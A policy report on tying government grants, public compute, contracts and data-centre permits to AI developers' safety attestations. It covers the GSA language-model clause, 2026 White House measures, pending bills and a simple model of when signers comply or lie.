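# Conditioning Public Funds or Computing Access on AI Developers' Safety Attestations

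## What a safety attestation is and how it is tied to money or computing time

A safety attestation is a signed written statement about the safety of the signer's work. For example, a laboratory might state that it tested a model before releasing it, or that it will keep a dangerous dataset out of training. Governments can make such a statement a condition of a grant, a contract or time on a public computer, meaning that an organisation or person must accept the requirement to receive or keep the benefit. Whoever receives the benefit is the recipient. Some governments now propose or use such conditions for artificial intelligence (AI).

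Attestation requirements are much older than AI policy. American universities that apply for research grants sign statements on flood insurance, conflicts of interest and foreign recruitment. Companies also signed statements about secure coding for software used by US agencies, until the White House dropped the requirement in January 2026. Most of the working examples in this report come from those programmes, so their lessons apply to AI by analogy.

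### The parts

An attestation condition has six parts: a benefit, a statement, a signer, some evidence (often none), a check and a penalty.

The benefit is usually money, but it can be entry to a market. Under the *Self Attestation Common Form* (2024) from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, a federal agency could use covered software once it had the signed form. The requirement did not apply to software that federal agencies wrote themselves or software that anyone could obtain free.

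The wording of an attestation determines what the signer is responsible for. *Required certifications*, a page of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the statement that every financial report for a federal grant must include. An official certifies that, to the best of his or her knowledge and belief, the report is "true, complete, and accurate". Because the statement covers only what the official knows and believes, an official who signs in good faith a report that later proves wrong has made a mistake but has not lied. The official also acknowledges that false information or the omission of a material fact may bring criminal, civil or administrative penalties.

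The grant rules require the signer to have authority to legally bind the recipient. The chief executive, or an employee with power to bind the company, had to sign the software form, according to Industrial Cyber's *US launches secure software development attestation form to enhance federal cybersecurity*. Some conditions also apply to individuals. The current proposal rules of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in *Chapter II*, require each senior researcher to certify personally, before the proposal is submitted and every year of the award, that they are not party to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program".

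Evidence is the part of an attestation most often missing. Congress required universities to describe, in each NSF proposal, a plan for training students in research ethics. NSF's *Responsible Conduct of Research* (2009) explains that the agency chose instead to collect a certification that a plan exists. The plan stays at the university, where NSF may ask to see it. One member of the public suggested that researchers include a short summary of the plan in the proposal. NSF replied that the idea had merit but that it preferred the method it already used for statements on matters such as drug-free workplaces. The software form allowed more evidence, since a producer could submit a third-party assessment, a check by someone other than the producer and the agency.

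In US grants, checking an attestation depends mainly on the government's right to examine records. HRSA's *Financial Assistance General Certifications and Representations*, a copy of the standard statements that applicants for federal grants renew each year, includes a promise to let the awarding agency and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine all records related to the award. The promise does not require either of them to do so.

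If a recipient breaks the terms of an award, eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* lets the agency impose specific conditions. If those cannot fix the problem, the agency may withhold payments, disallow costs, suspend or end the award, start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards, or refuse further money for the project. A signer who lies in an attestation is subject to false-statement law and the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for federal money with triple damages and lets private whistleblowers sue.

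### Computing power and public compute

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This computing power, known in the field as "compute", is the main input to training that a government can withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of compute as a policy tool, reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Developers paid for it because larger training runs reliably produced more capable models. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them once they are public. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can cut a user off, two users cannot occupy the same capacity at once, and an operator can count the hours used. This makes it convenient to attach conditions to compute. Compute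 is a cruder measure of danger, since developers can sometimes improve a finished model a great deal with little more of it.

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns, pays for or allocates. The United States has the National AI Research Resource, Britain the AI Research Resource, and the European Union a network called EuroHPC. NAISS's *General Terms of Use* (2026) describe Sweden's national service as open to public and commercial users but aimed mainly at open academic research, with time available to researchers through competitive proposals. A government can build its own machines or hand out credits for commercial clouds. Credits are quicker to administer, though they can entrench the largest cloud companies. The American and British programmes exist largely to narrow the gap between industry, which holds most AI compute, and academics, whose supply has grown far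 more slowly.

### One application, from form to repayment

Suppose a university group wants to train a language model on chemistry papers. Its lead professor applies to a national programme for 400,000 chip-hours and $300,000 to pay two researchers. A chemistry model might help someone make a poison, so the agency running the programme requires a safety attestation. The university must state that the group will use the hours only for this project and that the group has a written procedure for stopping a training run when warning signs appear. Before the group releases the model, the university must sign a second statement that the model passed a named test of whether it gives help with toxic agents.

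The professor cannot sign for the university, so the form goes to a research officer who can. She has forty other applications to handle that week. She emails the professor to ask whether the procedure exists, he says it does, and she signs. The agency receives only the form. Each student in the group separately clicks to accept the computing centre's rules, much as researchers accept ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* online before they use that American network of shared research computers. The agreements a real centre requires can depend on who funds the project. The *Institutional User Agreements* of NERSC, a US Department of Energy centre, show that a federally funded project needs only the use policy, while one without federal funds needs a further agreement and proprietary industrial work needs a different one.

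Once the agency makes the award, the accounts open, and from then on the invented terms resemble those of real centres. The *User Policies* of TACC, the University of Texas's supercomputing centre, allow users to run only work related to the project for which they received the time. The *Conditions of Use* of Pawsey, an Australian centre, make the lead investigator accountable for all activity under the project and reserve a right to suspend anyone's access at any time. Empire AI, which provides shared computing for research in New York State, requires a brief project report and a single slide one month after an allocation ends, and a group that doesn't submit them cannot get another allocation.

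In the eighth month the agency asks for records. The job logs show that 50,000 hours went into a different model for a company that sponsors the group. The stopping procedure exists, but it is two pages long and the professor wrote it three weeks after the research officer signed.

The agency suspends the accounts and disallows the salary costs of the side project, so the university has to pay back $35,000. The university cannot return the computing hours, because they have already been used. The agency can recover their value only if its terms set a price per hour in advance. A drafter who borrows the usual US grant remedies could easily miss this, since those remedies concern payments and costs. The missing procedure is more serious. The research officer believed what she signed, but the professor knew it was untrue. Because the procedure did not exist on the day she signed, the university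 may have made a false statement as well as broken the terms. If the agency had never asked, a short report and a slide would have been enough to close the file.

### Belief, conduct, plan and result

The university in this case signed statements of several sorts, and they differ a good deal in what anyone could do with them afterwards.

A belief attestation concerns the signer's opinions, memberships or loyalties. For example, an AI developer might attest that its researchers "accept that advanced AI could escape human control". Informed people disagree about whether it could, and an inspector who doubted the signer's sincerity would have almost no evidence to check.

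A conduct attestation concerns what a developer has done or will do, and those acts leave evidence. If a laboratory states that it trained nothing on pathogen data with its public computing hours, its logs and datasets can confirm or contradict the statement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sketches chips that could supply part of the proof, by producing signed measurements of the computation in a training run or by confirming that a developer carried out certain safety evaluations. Engineers also call this kind of proof attestation, which causes some confusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "hardware attestation" as cryptographically signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state. Such a record does not involve an official who made a promise and could face a penalty.

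Some conduct is easy to count but hard to judge. If a developer attests that a fifth of its allocation went to safety research, the operator can add up the hours. But telling safety research from capability research, which makes models more powerful, is difficult, and legitimate safety research can also advance capability, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

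A plan attestation states that a procedure exists, for example, "we have a process for halting a training run". The ethics-training certification is one, and NSF now collects another about safe working environments for off-site research. When several universities asked NSF in 2009 what the ethics training should contain, it declined to set a standard because needs vary. It also let each institution choose how to verify that students had taken the training. This approach is defensible where nobody yet knows the right procedure, as in much of AI safety. But a plan attestation remains true even if the plan is thin or nobody follows it.

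A result attestation reports an outcome, such as "the model passed this test". How much it tells an agency depends on who chose the test and which version of the model was tested, although the named test and numerical score make this look like the firmest kind of attestation. The developer may also keep adjusting the model afterwards. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that behavioural testing cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. Even if that is too strong, a pass describes only what one version did on one set of questions. In the invented case, the university could report a true score for the chemistry model, and a student could retrain it the next week at a small fraction of the original cost.

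### The loyalty oath

The loyalty oath is the obvious historical precedent. In the early Cold War, Los Angeles made its employees swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force, had not done so in the previous five years, and belonged to no group that did. A 1954 California law required people to sign a similar oath to receive a property-tax exemption. Lawrence Speiser, a lawyer and Second World War veteran, refused and took his case to the Supreme Court. From 1958, students had to sign a similar affidavit to get a federal loan.

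A loyalty oath works like a safety condition. To receive a benefit, a person signs a set statement without attaching evidence and faces a penalty for lying. But loyalty is a state of mind, so an oath gives an inspector little to check beyond facts such as party membership, which a witness or a membership list might prove. A safety statement can concern things an inspector could examine, such as hours, datasets and test scores. A teacher who swore a loyalty oath also spoke only for herself, whereas the research officer in the invented case speaks for an institution about events in somebody else's laboratory.

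The comparison becomes strong again when the attestation is vaguely worded. If a university must state that it is "committed to responsible AI", no act would clearly make the statement false. A researcher who objects to signing then has much the same complaint as Speiser, that the state is asking people to profess the right attitude.

### Condition or licence

A licensing law forbids an activity without a regulator's permission, and a company cannot avoid the requirement by turning down public money. One prominent proposal for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would require a licence to obtain or use large amounts of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports critics' concerns that licensing could raise barriers to competition, centralise power and let the regulated companies capture the regulator. A condition on public funding or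 computing time binds only those who want that benefit. A university that dislikes an attestation's wording can refuse to sign, lose the computing hours and lawfully continue training models with compute from elsewhere, which is its outside option.

Tying safety attestations to public funds or computing time is attractive to a government that wants to act quickly, because no legislature has to create a regulator and the agency can use its existing forms and staff. Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Certifications and representations*, US agencies may already require certifications from recipients every year, and more often from a recipient that has failed a requirement, unless the Constitution, a statute or a regulation prohibits it. Supporters can add that people who take public money owe the public some assurance in return.

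The software attestation shows why some distrust this approach. Less than two years after CISA finished the form, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), withdrew the government-wide requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He complained that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies will now set their own requirements, a move away from a single form for everybody, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). This is one administration's judgment of its predecessor's programme, so it is limited evidence. Still, it shows that when officials impose a condition by memorandum, their successors can remove it the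 same way. The withdrawal also left the underlying problem in place. Vought's own memorandum starts from the fact that agencies depend on commercial products and must rely on the producers to make them secure, which is why a government would ask for a signed attestation.

By 2024 most major developers of large models belonged to one of the big cloud companies or had a compute partnership with one, so a condition on public compute has little effect on them. It mainly affects the academics whom public compute is meant to help. A condition on government contracts could affect the large developers, but only to the extent that they want those contracts.

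## What governments now ask AI developers and researchers to sign

The clearest current example of AI-specific terms tied to public money is a US procurement clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, now adds it to contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The White House also has two voluntary arrangements with frontier AI developers, but neither comes with money. As of December 2026, most other ideas, including safety rules for public compute and security terms for data centres, are bills or proposals.

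### The GSA contract clause

GSA issued the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulations. The journalist Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a class deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking with public comment. A later administrator could therefore drop the clause, much as the White House dropped the software attestation.

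The clause applies only if a purchase meets two conditions, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government must be buying a system in which the language model is a "material feature", and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it. An agency that buys a chatbot to draft letters to veterans would meet both conditions, but a cleaning company whose accountants use a chatbot for their own invoices would not.

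Most of the contractor's duties concern data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a contractor may not train models on government data without express permission, must keep that data separate from other customers' data, and must delete it when the contract ends. The contractor must also disclose whether anyone changed the model at a foreign government's request. If the system reaches an answer through several steps, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded.

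Two provisions address the safety of the model itself. A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its output more biased or less truthful. The government may also run automated tests of the model, including for safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem.

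Subcontractors provide written attestations because a company that sells an AI tool often did not make the model inside it. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor shows compliance partly through these attestations, along with contract terms it passes down to subcontractors and records of its own checks. Existing audit or security certifications can also help, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), but the contractor stays responsible even when it does not control the model.

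Suppose a small software company sells the government the letter-writing tool, which runs on a frontier developer's model. The company collects and files the developer's attestation that it can handle government data properly. Some months later the developer updates the model, and the new version refuses fewer dangerous requests. The company must notify the government within seven days, but it will learn of the change only if the developer mentions it or if the company tests the model before and after the update. The Legal 500 therefore advises contractors to write information-sharing duties into their agreements with suppliers.

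The notice duty also has a gap, because it covers only a decline from the model's starting point. A contractor whose model had weak guardrails on the first day has no decline to report. A separate duty requires contractors to report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, but only once they have "actual knowledge" of one, which a contractor that does not look may never have. Government testing could make up for both weaknesses, but officials are not required to do it, just as they are not required to examine grant records.

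GSA softened the clause twice before settling on this text. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to include the terms in contracts for AI capabilities generally. It banned AI components that non-US entities made or controlled and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), licensed the government to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". A similarly broad range of uses was at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the developer Anthropic. GSA withdrew the ban and the licence in June.

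The June draft still required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". People disagree about what a neutral answer is on most political questions, so no test could have settled whether a contractor had kept this promise. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, which a contractor can document. But officials can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and the clause lets them decide what that means.

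Contractors got much of what they asked for. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft. But it objected to compliance burdens and to duties it considered unworkable for open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download. These developers may not know that a contractor uses their model. Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause binds only subcontractors that handle government data. This limit is fair to open-weight developers, but the people who know most about how the model behaves may then have no duty to the government.

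*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. Mondaq expects industry to keep objecting that the clause overrides contractors' commercial terms. The argument for overriding them is that standard terms usually protect the seller, while an agency that puts sensitive data into a model it did not build needs to hear when something goes wrong.

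### Early access to frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives frontier developers a way to let the government examine their models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Early access could help defenders of hospitals, banks and power companies fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

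The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route of attack. The classified test accordingly covers cyber capabilities but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

The order neither pays developers to take part nor penalises them for staying out. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. An earlier draft sought 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order directs the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants who develop AI tools that find software flaws, but does not make those grants depend on taking part in the tests.

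Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but pointed to the extensive machinery it creates, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Social and commercial pressure could make refusal difficult, because a developer that hopes to sell to the same government may not want to stay out if its main competitors all take part.

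Because the White House framework is still confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a participating developer signs anything, or what it owes the government if it changes the model after the tests. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post, reports that White House officials went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. That month, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential. In September, a coalition of advocates urged the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

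The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres act as third-party assessors, while agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from the developers and already have secure facilities. It also recommends that the US standards institute, NIST, publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. Adding an assessor would take time, which matters because the whole window is 30 days.

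### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects a same-day order for the government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' four commitments. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as the developer intends. An internal team will check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

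The Accord is closer to a safety attestation than the GSA clause is, because company leaders signed promises about the safety of their models. But no public benefit depends on signing the Accord or keeping those promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

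Some of the promises are easier to check than others. It is easy to verify that a company has an outside auditor, but people could argue for years about whether its controls are "robust". A company could also try hard to keep its promise that models will not hack systems in unintended ways and still break it. Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could keep the promise to have an outside auditor with a month-long examination of its systems and another with a short review of its paperwork.

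Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. Without a new law, an agency could make the auditor commitment binding on a supplier by copying it into a contract, so that a supplier without an auditor would be in breach.

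### Land, permits and tax breaks

Frontier developers also need sites, electricity and permits for their data centres, and governments control much of the supply. President Biden's order of 14 January 2025 offered federal land for very large AI data centres. In return, companies had to bear the costs, meet security standards and evaluate the national-security implications of the models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, when he issued his own order on faster permits for data centres. Biden's terms lasted about six months, too short a time to show how developers would behave under them.

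The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar exchange in 2025. In "Special Compute Zones," the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. In return, AI and computing companies would accept security requirements strong enough to protect their models from foreign states.

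IFP argues that strong security takes money and time, so a developer that adopts it alone falls behind rivals that don't, even if all of them would prefer to be secure. If secure companies could build faster, security would become a sensible commercial choice. IFP would start from existing standards that an assessor can check against, including the US Defense Department's highest level of contractor cybersecurity certification, but it admits that these do not fully cover AI data centres. Its conditions protect models from theft but would do little about a model that its own developer trained badly.

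The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, would use the same kind of leverage for nearly opposite ends. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* recommends that the government repeal or cut its subsidies for AI companies and set conditions on any support that remains. Data centres would have to pay the full cost of the electricity system that serves them, use renewable energy and pay workers a living wage. Companies could not use any funds for stock buybacks for a set period. A separate page, *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public*, applies the same terms to federal investment in AI companies themselves.

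None of these conditions concerns how a model behaves, but AI Now's approach to proof applies to AI safety by analogy. AI Now would not accept a company's own attestation as evidence of compliance. It would require wage records from the unemployment insurance system for claims about jobs and audited utility invoices for claims about electricity costs. A company that fell short would automatically repay a proportional share of its support. An auditor can find a missing wage record much more easily than a missing safety procedure, so AI developers might have to produce new records before such a rule could work for model safety.

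The two proposals disagree most about speed. IFP would reward good security with fast permits, while AI Now would bar federal approvals that bypass state and local authorities. Supporters of IFP's approach worry that delay would push AI infrastructure to other countries. AI Now replies that public money should not help a company avoid the people who will live beside its data centre.

### Conditions on public compute

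Researchers who use shared computers already accept rules, but those described earlier for American and Australian centres mainly concern who may use the machine and for which project. The CREATE AI Act would add rules about safety. As introduced in March 2025, the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2385*, 2025) would permanently establish in law the National AI Research Resource, which IFP described that year as a pilot.

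Under the bill, an organisation outside government would run the resource, and an office at NSF would supervise it. The head of that office, acting through the organisation, would have to set requirements on privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness, and create processes for reviewing how applications address those subjects and for auditing research done with the resource.

The bill does not specify a statement for applicants to sign, so the operator could require anything from a one-line attestation to a detailed safety plan from every applicant. The audit power matters more because it covers the research as well as the application. An auditor could examine what a group trained months into a project, not just what it promised at the start. The bill also provides for confidential and anonymous reports from students, employees and others about breaches of its scientific-integrity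 guidance. Such reports could help because a student may know long before an auditor that a group's stopping procedure is fictitious.

The bill would also give a "significant percentage" of computing time to projects mainly about safety, security, ethics or similar subjects, and give them priority when demand exceeds supply. This gives applicants a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work. A group that wants a stronger chemistry model could present its project as research into chemical risks. The operator would need reviewers who can tell the difference, which is hard, as Gan pointed out, and those reviewers are often researchers competing for the same computing time.

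Some access rules are simpler to apply. The bill excludes anyone who works for, or has authority to act for, certain foreign countries, and the NSF director must enforce this. New users would receive training in ethics and safety. The operator could also set stricter security requirements for riskier uses, so a student with a small language project would not face the checks meant for someone working with pathogen data.

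### Reviews for every developer

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would apply even to developers that turn down public money. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for the most capable models. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each model, along with information about its training, its safety tests and their plans for deployment. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

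The NSA would have 30 days for each review, and could take 30 more. A developer could generally deploy the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. That exception protects developers from indefinite delay, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be deployed because an understaffed agency ran late.

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national-security oversight. Outside testing organisations can help developers, he says, but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal partly addresses this concern, since its federally funded centres already do classified work. Mandatory review invites the same objections as licensing. Trump's June order also opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

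In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a narrower rule, a safety review tied to government contracts. A developer could still decline the contract and release its model. Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota have also proposed a purchasing rule, the CHINA FIREWALL Act. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. An agency can check a model's country of origin more easily than its safety, but origin is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

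### Who can walk away

These measures differ in how easily a developer can escape them.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| GSA language-model clause | In force since 19 October 2026 | Sell no covered systems through GSA |
| June 2026 order on early access | In force; taking part is voluntary | Stay out of the framework |
| White House Accord | Signed; no legal force | Decline to sign, or break it without legal penalty |
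| January 2025 order on federal land | Revoked in July 2025 | Build on private land |
| CREATE AI Act | Bill introduced in March 2025 | Use other computing capacity |
| Special Compute Zones | Proposal | Build outside the zones |
| AI Now's conditions | Proposal | Give up federal support |
| American AI Security Act | Bill introduced in November 2026 | Keep the covered model unreleased |

Access rules are one reason public compute gives a government little leverage over frontier developers. The CREATE AI Act would admit researchers, students, government agencies, nonprofits and small businesses that already have federal funding. A large AI company could not apply unless officials created a new category for it. Europe's AI Factories, which offer time on public supercomputers, and the Canadian and Indian compute programmes also focus on smaller companies or researchers.

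Private AI resources are far larger than public ones. Isambard-AI, the largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, has about 5,400 AI chips, while Elon Musk's xAI had around 200,000 in one Memphis complex by 2025. Canada set aside up to 300 million Canadian dollars to help smaller companies pay for computing. IFP put worldwide private spending on AI in the trillions of dollars. That figure is loose, but even a hundredth of it would be many times Canada's fund.

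A safety condition on public compute could still affect the field in the long run, because students who use these machines may later work for frontier developers and bring their habits with them. It could also reach start-ups before they are large enough to ignore it. But a university group that cannot pay for commercial cloud computing has little choice about signing, even though it is much less likely than a frontier developer to train a dangerous model.

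Government contracts reach the large developers more directly. The GSA clause also covers models that a developer sells through another company, if the developer handles government data. But a developer with hundreds of millions of private users might give up its government customers rather than agree to a costly safety condition.

Tax breaks would be harder to refuse. AI Now counts as federal support a rule that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of computing equipment from their taxable income. Frontier developers and their cloud partners buy enormous amounts of this equipment, so a company that rejected terms attached to the deduction would pay more tax up front than competitors that accepted them. Almost every large builder of data centres would probably sign. But because so many companies use the deduction, attaching a condition to it would come close to the general regulation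 that conditions are supposed to avoid.

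## What a recipient weighs before signing

A recipient that wants the money or computing time can sign the attestation and do the work, refuse to sign, or sign and leave the work undone. A small model of this choice shows when an attestation changes what recipients do and when it mostly attracts those willing to lie.

### The model in words and symbols

Complying can take staff time, require testing or delay a project. A recipient can avoid these burdens by signing falsely, but the government may find out. Honest signers also run a risk if the wording is vague, because an official may read "adequate testing" more strictly than the laboratory did. Some people dislike lying enough to give up money to avoid it. A recipient can also refuse to sign and turn to its best alternative to the public funds or computing access.

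Let V be the value of the benefit to the recipient, c the cost of real compliance, and F the loss if the government judges the statement false. The chance of that loss is p for a false signer and q for an honest one. The signer's dislike of lying, measured in money, is h, and the outside option is A. The three choices are then worth:

- comply and sign: V − c − qF
- sign falsely: V − pF − h
- refuse: A

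V is the same whether a recipient signs honestly or falsely, so it cancels out. Complying is better than lying when (p − q)F + h > c, meaning that the extra punishment a liar can expect, (p − q)F, plus the dislike of lying, h, outweighs the cost of the work, c.

Suppose an agency offers an invented laboratory a grant worth $10 million. The safety tests in the attestation cost $1 million, a statement judged false costs $30 million, and the director has no objection to lying. So V = 10, c = 1, F = 30 and h = 0. The value of each choice, in millions of dollars, depends on the check and the wording:

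| Invented case | p | q | Comply and sign | Sign falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check, clear wording | 0.02 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Better check, clear wording | 0.05 | 0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Better check, vague wording | 0.05 | 0.03 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

With the weak check, a liar expects to lose 2% of $30 million, or $600,000, which is less than the tests cost. If the chance of detection rises to 5%, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the tests become cheaper than lying. If the wording is also vague, the government still catches 5% of liars, but an honest laboratory now expects to lose $900,000 to a mistaken judgment, so lying is cheaper again.

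The difference between p and q protects honest signers. With these costs, the government must be at least 3.3 percentage points more likely to catch a liar than to punish an honest signer by mistake. If the two chances are equal, no penalty is large enough to make a director with h = 0 run the tests, because running them does not reduce the risk of being penalized.

A government might respond by doubling the penalty to $60 million. In the vague case, complying would then be worth 7.2 and lying 7.0, so a laboratory that signed would run the tests. But signing would be worth less than before, whether the laboratory complied or lied. A laboratory with an outside option worth 7.5 would have signed under the smaller penalty but would now refuse.

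### Who refuses

A recipient does best to refuse when A, the value of its outside option, is greater than the value of either kind of signing. Harvard's wealth, for example, gives it a better outside option than most universities have. For a group that can't pay for computing time elsewhere, A is close to zero.

Outside options also affect which laboratories sign. Suppose that, in the vague case, a private foundation offers two laboratories a smaller grant worth $8.3 million. The first laboratory's director doesn't mind lying, so she signs falsely and gets $8.5 million. The second director would pay $2 million to avoid lying. Signing falsely is worth only $6.5 million to him and complying is worth $8.1 million, so he takes the foundation's grant. The agency ends up funding the laboratory that won't run the tests. If the wording had been clear, complying would have been worth $9.0 million,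 and the second director would have taken the agency's money and run them.

If the foundation offered less than 8.1, the second director would sign and comply, and if it offered more than 8.5, both would refuse. A laboratory that already runs the tests for its own reasons has no extra cost, so c = 0. It gets 9.1 from signing honestly and has no reason to lie, but the attestation has not changed its conduct. The agency's difficulty is that the true and false signed forms look the same.

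The model also assumes that recipients know p and q, but in practice they guess. A laboratory that has read about one alarming case may overestimate q, while one that has signed forms for twenty years without an inspection may think p is almost zero.

### How the False Claims Act sets the loss

In the United States, F depends heavily on the False Claims Act, which triples the government's loss to set damages. In the example, F is $30 million if a court treats the whole $10 million grant as the loss, and less if the court finds a smaller loss.

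A violator also owes a penalty for each false claim, which rose in July 2025 to between $14,308 and $28,619, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) still gives those figures. If the invented laboratory requested payment every month for three years, its 36 claims would add about $515,000 to $1.03 million. Penalties make up more of the total when someone makes many small claims. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a judgment of about $31 million against a salesman over pharmacy referrals, of which $14.7 million was penalties.

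Most of these numbers matter less in a settlement. The Justice Department has traditionally not sought penalties when it settles, to encourage companies to cooperate. But in February 2026 an official said the department expected to seek them in cases about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, and its first such settlement included penalties.

F is harder to estimate for public compute. The Act covers claims for money or property, so a court might have to decide whether an application for chip-hours is such a claim, and then put a price on the hours.

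#### A false statement of fact

A recipient does not owe triple damages just because it broke a promise. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Detroit in a case about transport for disabled passengers. Whistleblowers alleged that the city's performance reports used a 40-minute pickup window instead of the federal standard of 30 minutes. Detroit had signed a statement that it "agrees to comply" with federal requirements. The court treated this as a promise about the future, which cannot support a claim of false certification. Gibson Dunn, which defends companies against such claims, expects lawyers to keep disputing the distinction because the Justice Department relies on certifications in its DEI investigations.

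The ruling matters for AI safety because many attestations could be written either as a statement of fact ("We tested the model before release") or as a promise ("We will test the model before release"). If a broken promise meant only that the laboratory had to repay the grant, F would fall from 30 to 10. Even with the better check and clear wording, lying would then be worth 9.5 and complying 9.0. The government could argue that the laboratory never intended to keep its promise, but that appeals court has never accepted this theory under the Act.

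#### Knowledge

The Act penalises only false statements that the signer knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth. In a 2023 case about the grocery company SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant actually believed. A company can't escape liability by later finding a reasonable reading of the rule that it did not believe when it made the claim.

This rule should keep q low, since a laboratory that sincerely misread a vague attestation did not lie. But the government can infer what a signer believed from its letters and emails. In a 2026 case, the government had refused a drug manufacturer's request to change a pricing rule. The manufacturer allegedly kept reporting its prices as though the rule had changed, and an appeals court let the case proceed. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it asked an agency whether a short test was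 "adequate", was told it wasn't, and signed anyway. Not asking, to avoid such an answer, would not be safe either, because of the rule on reckless disregard.

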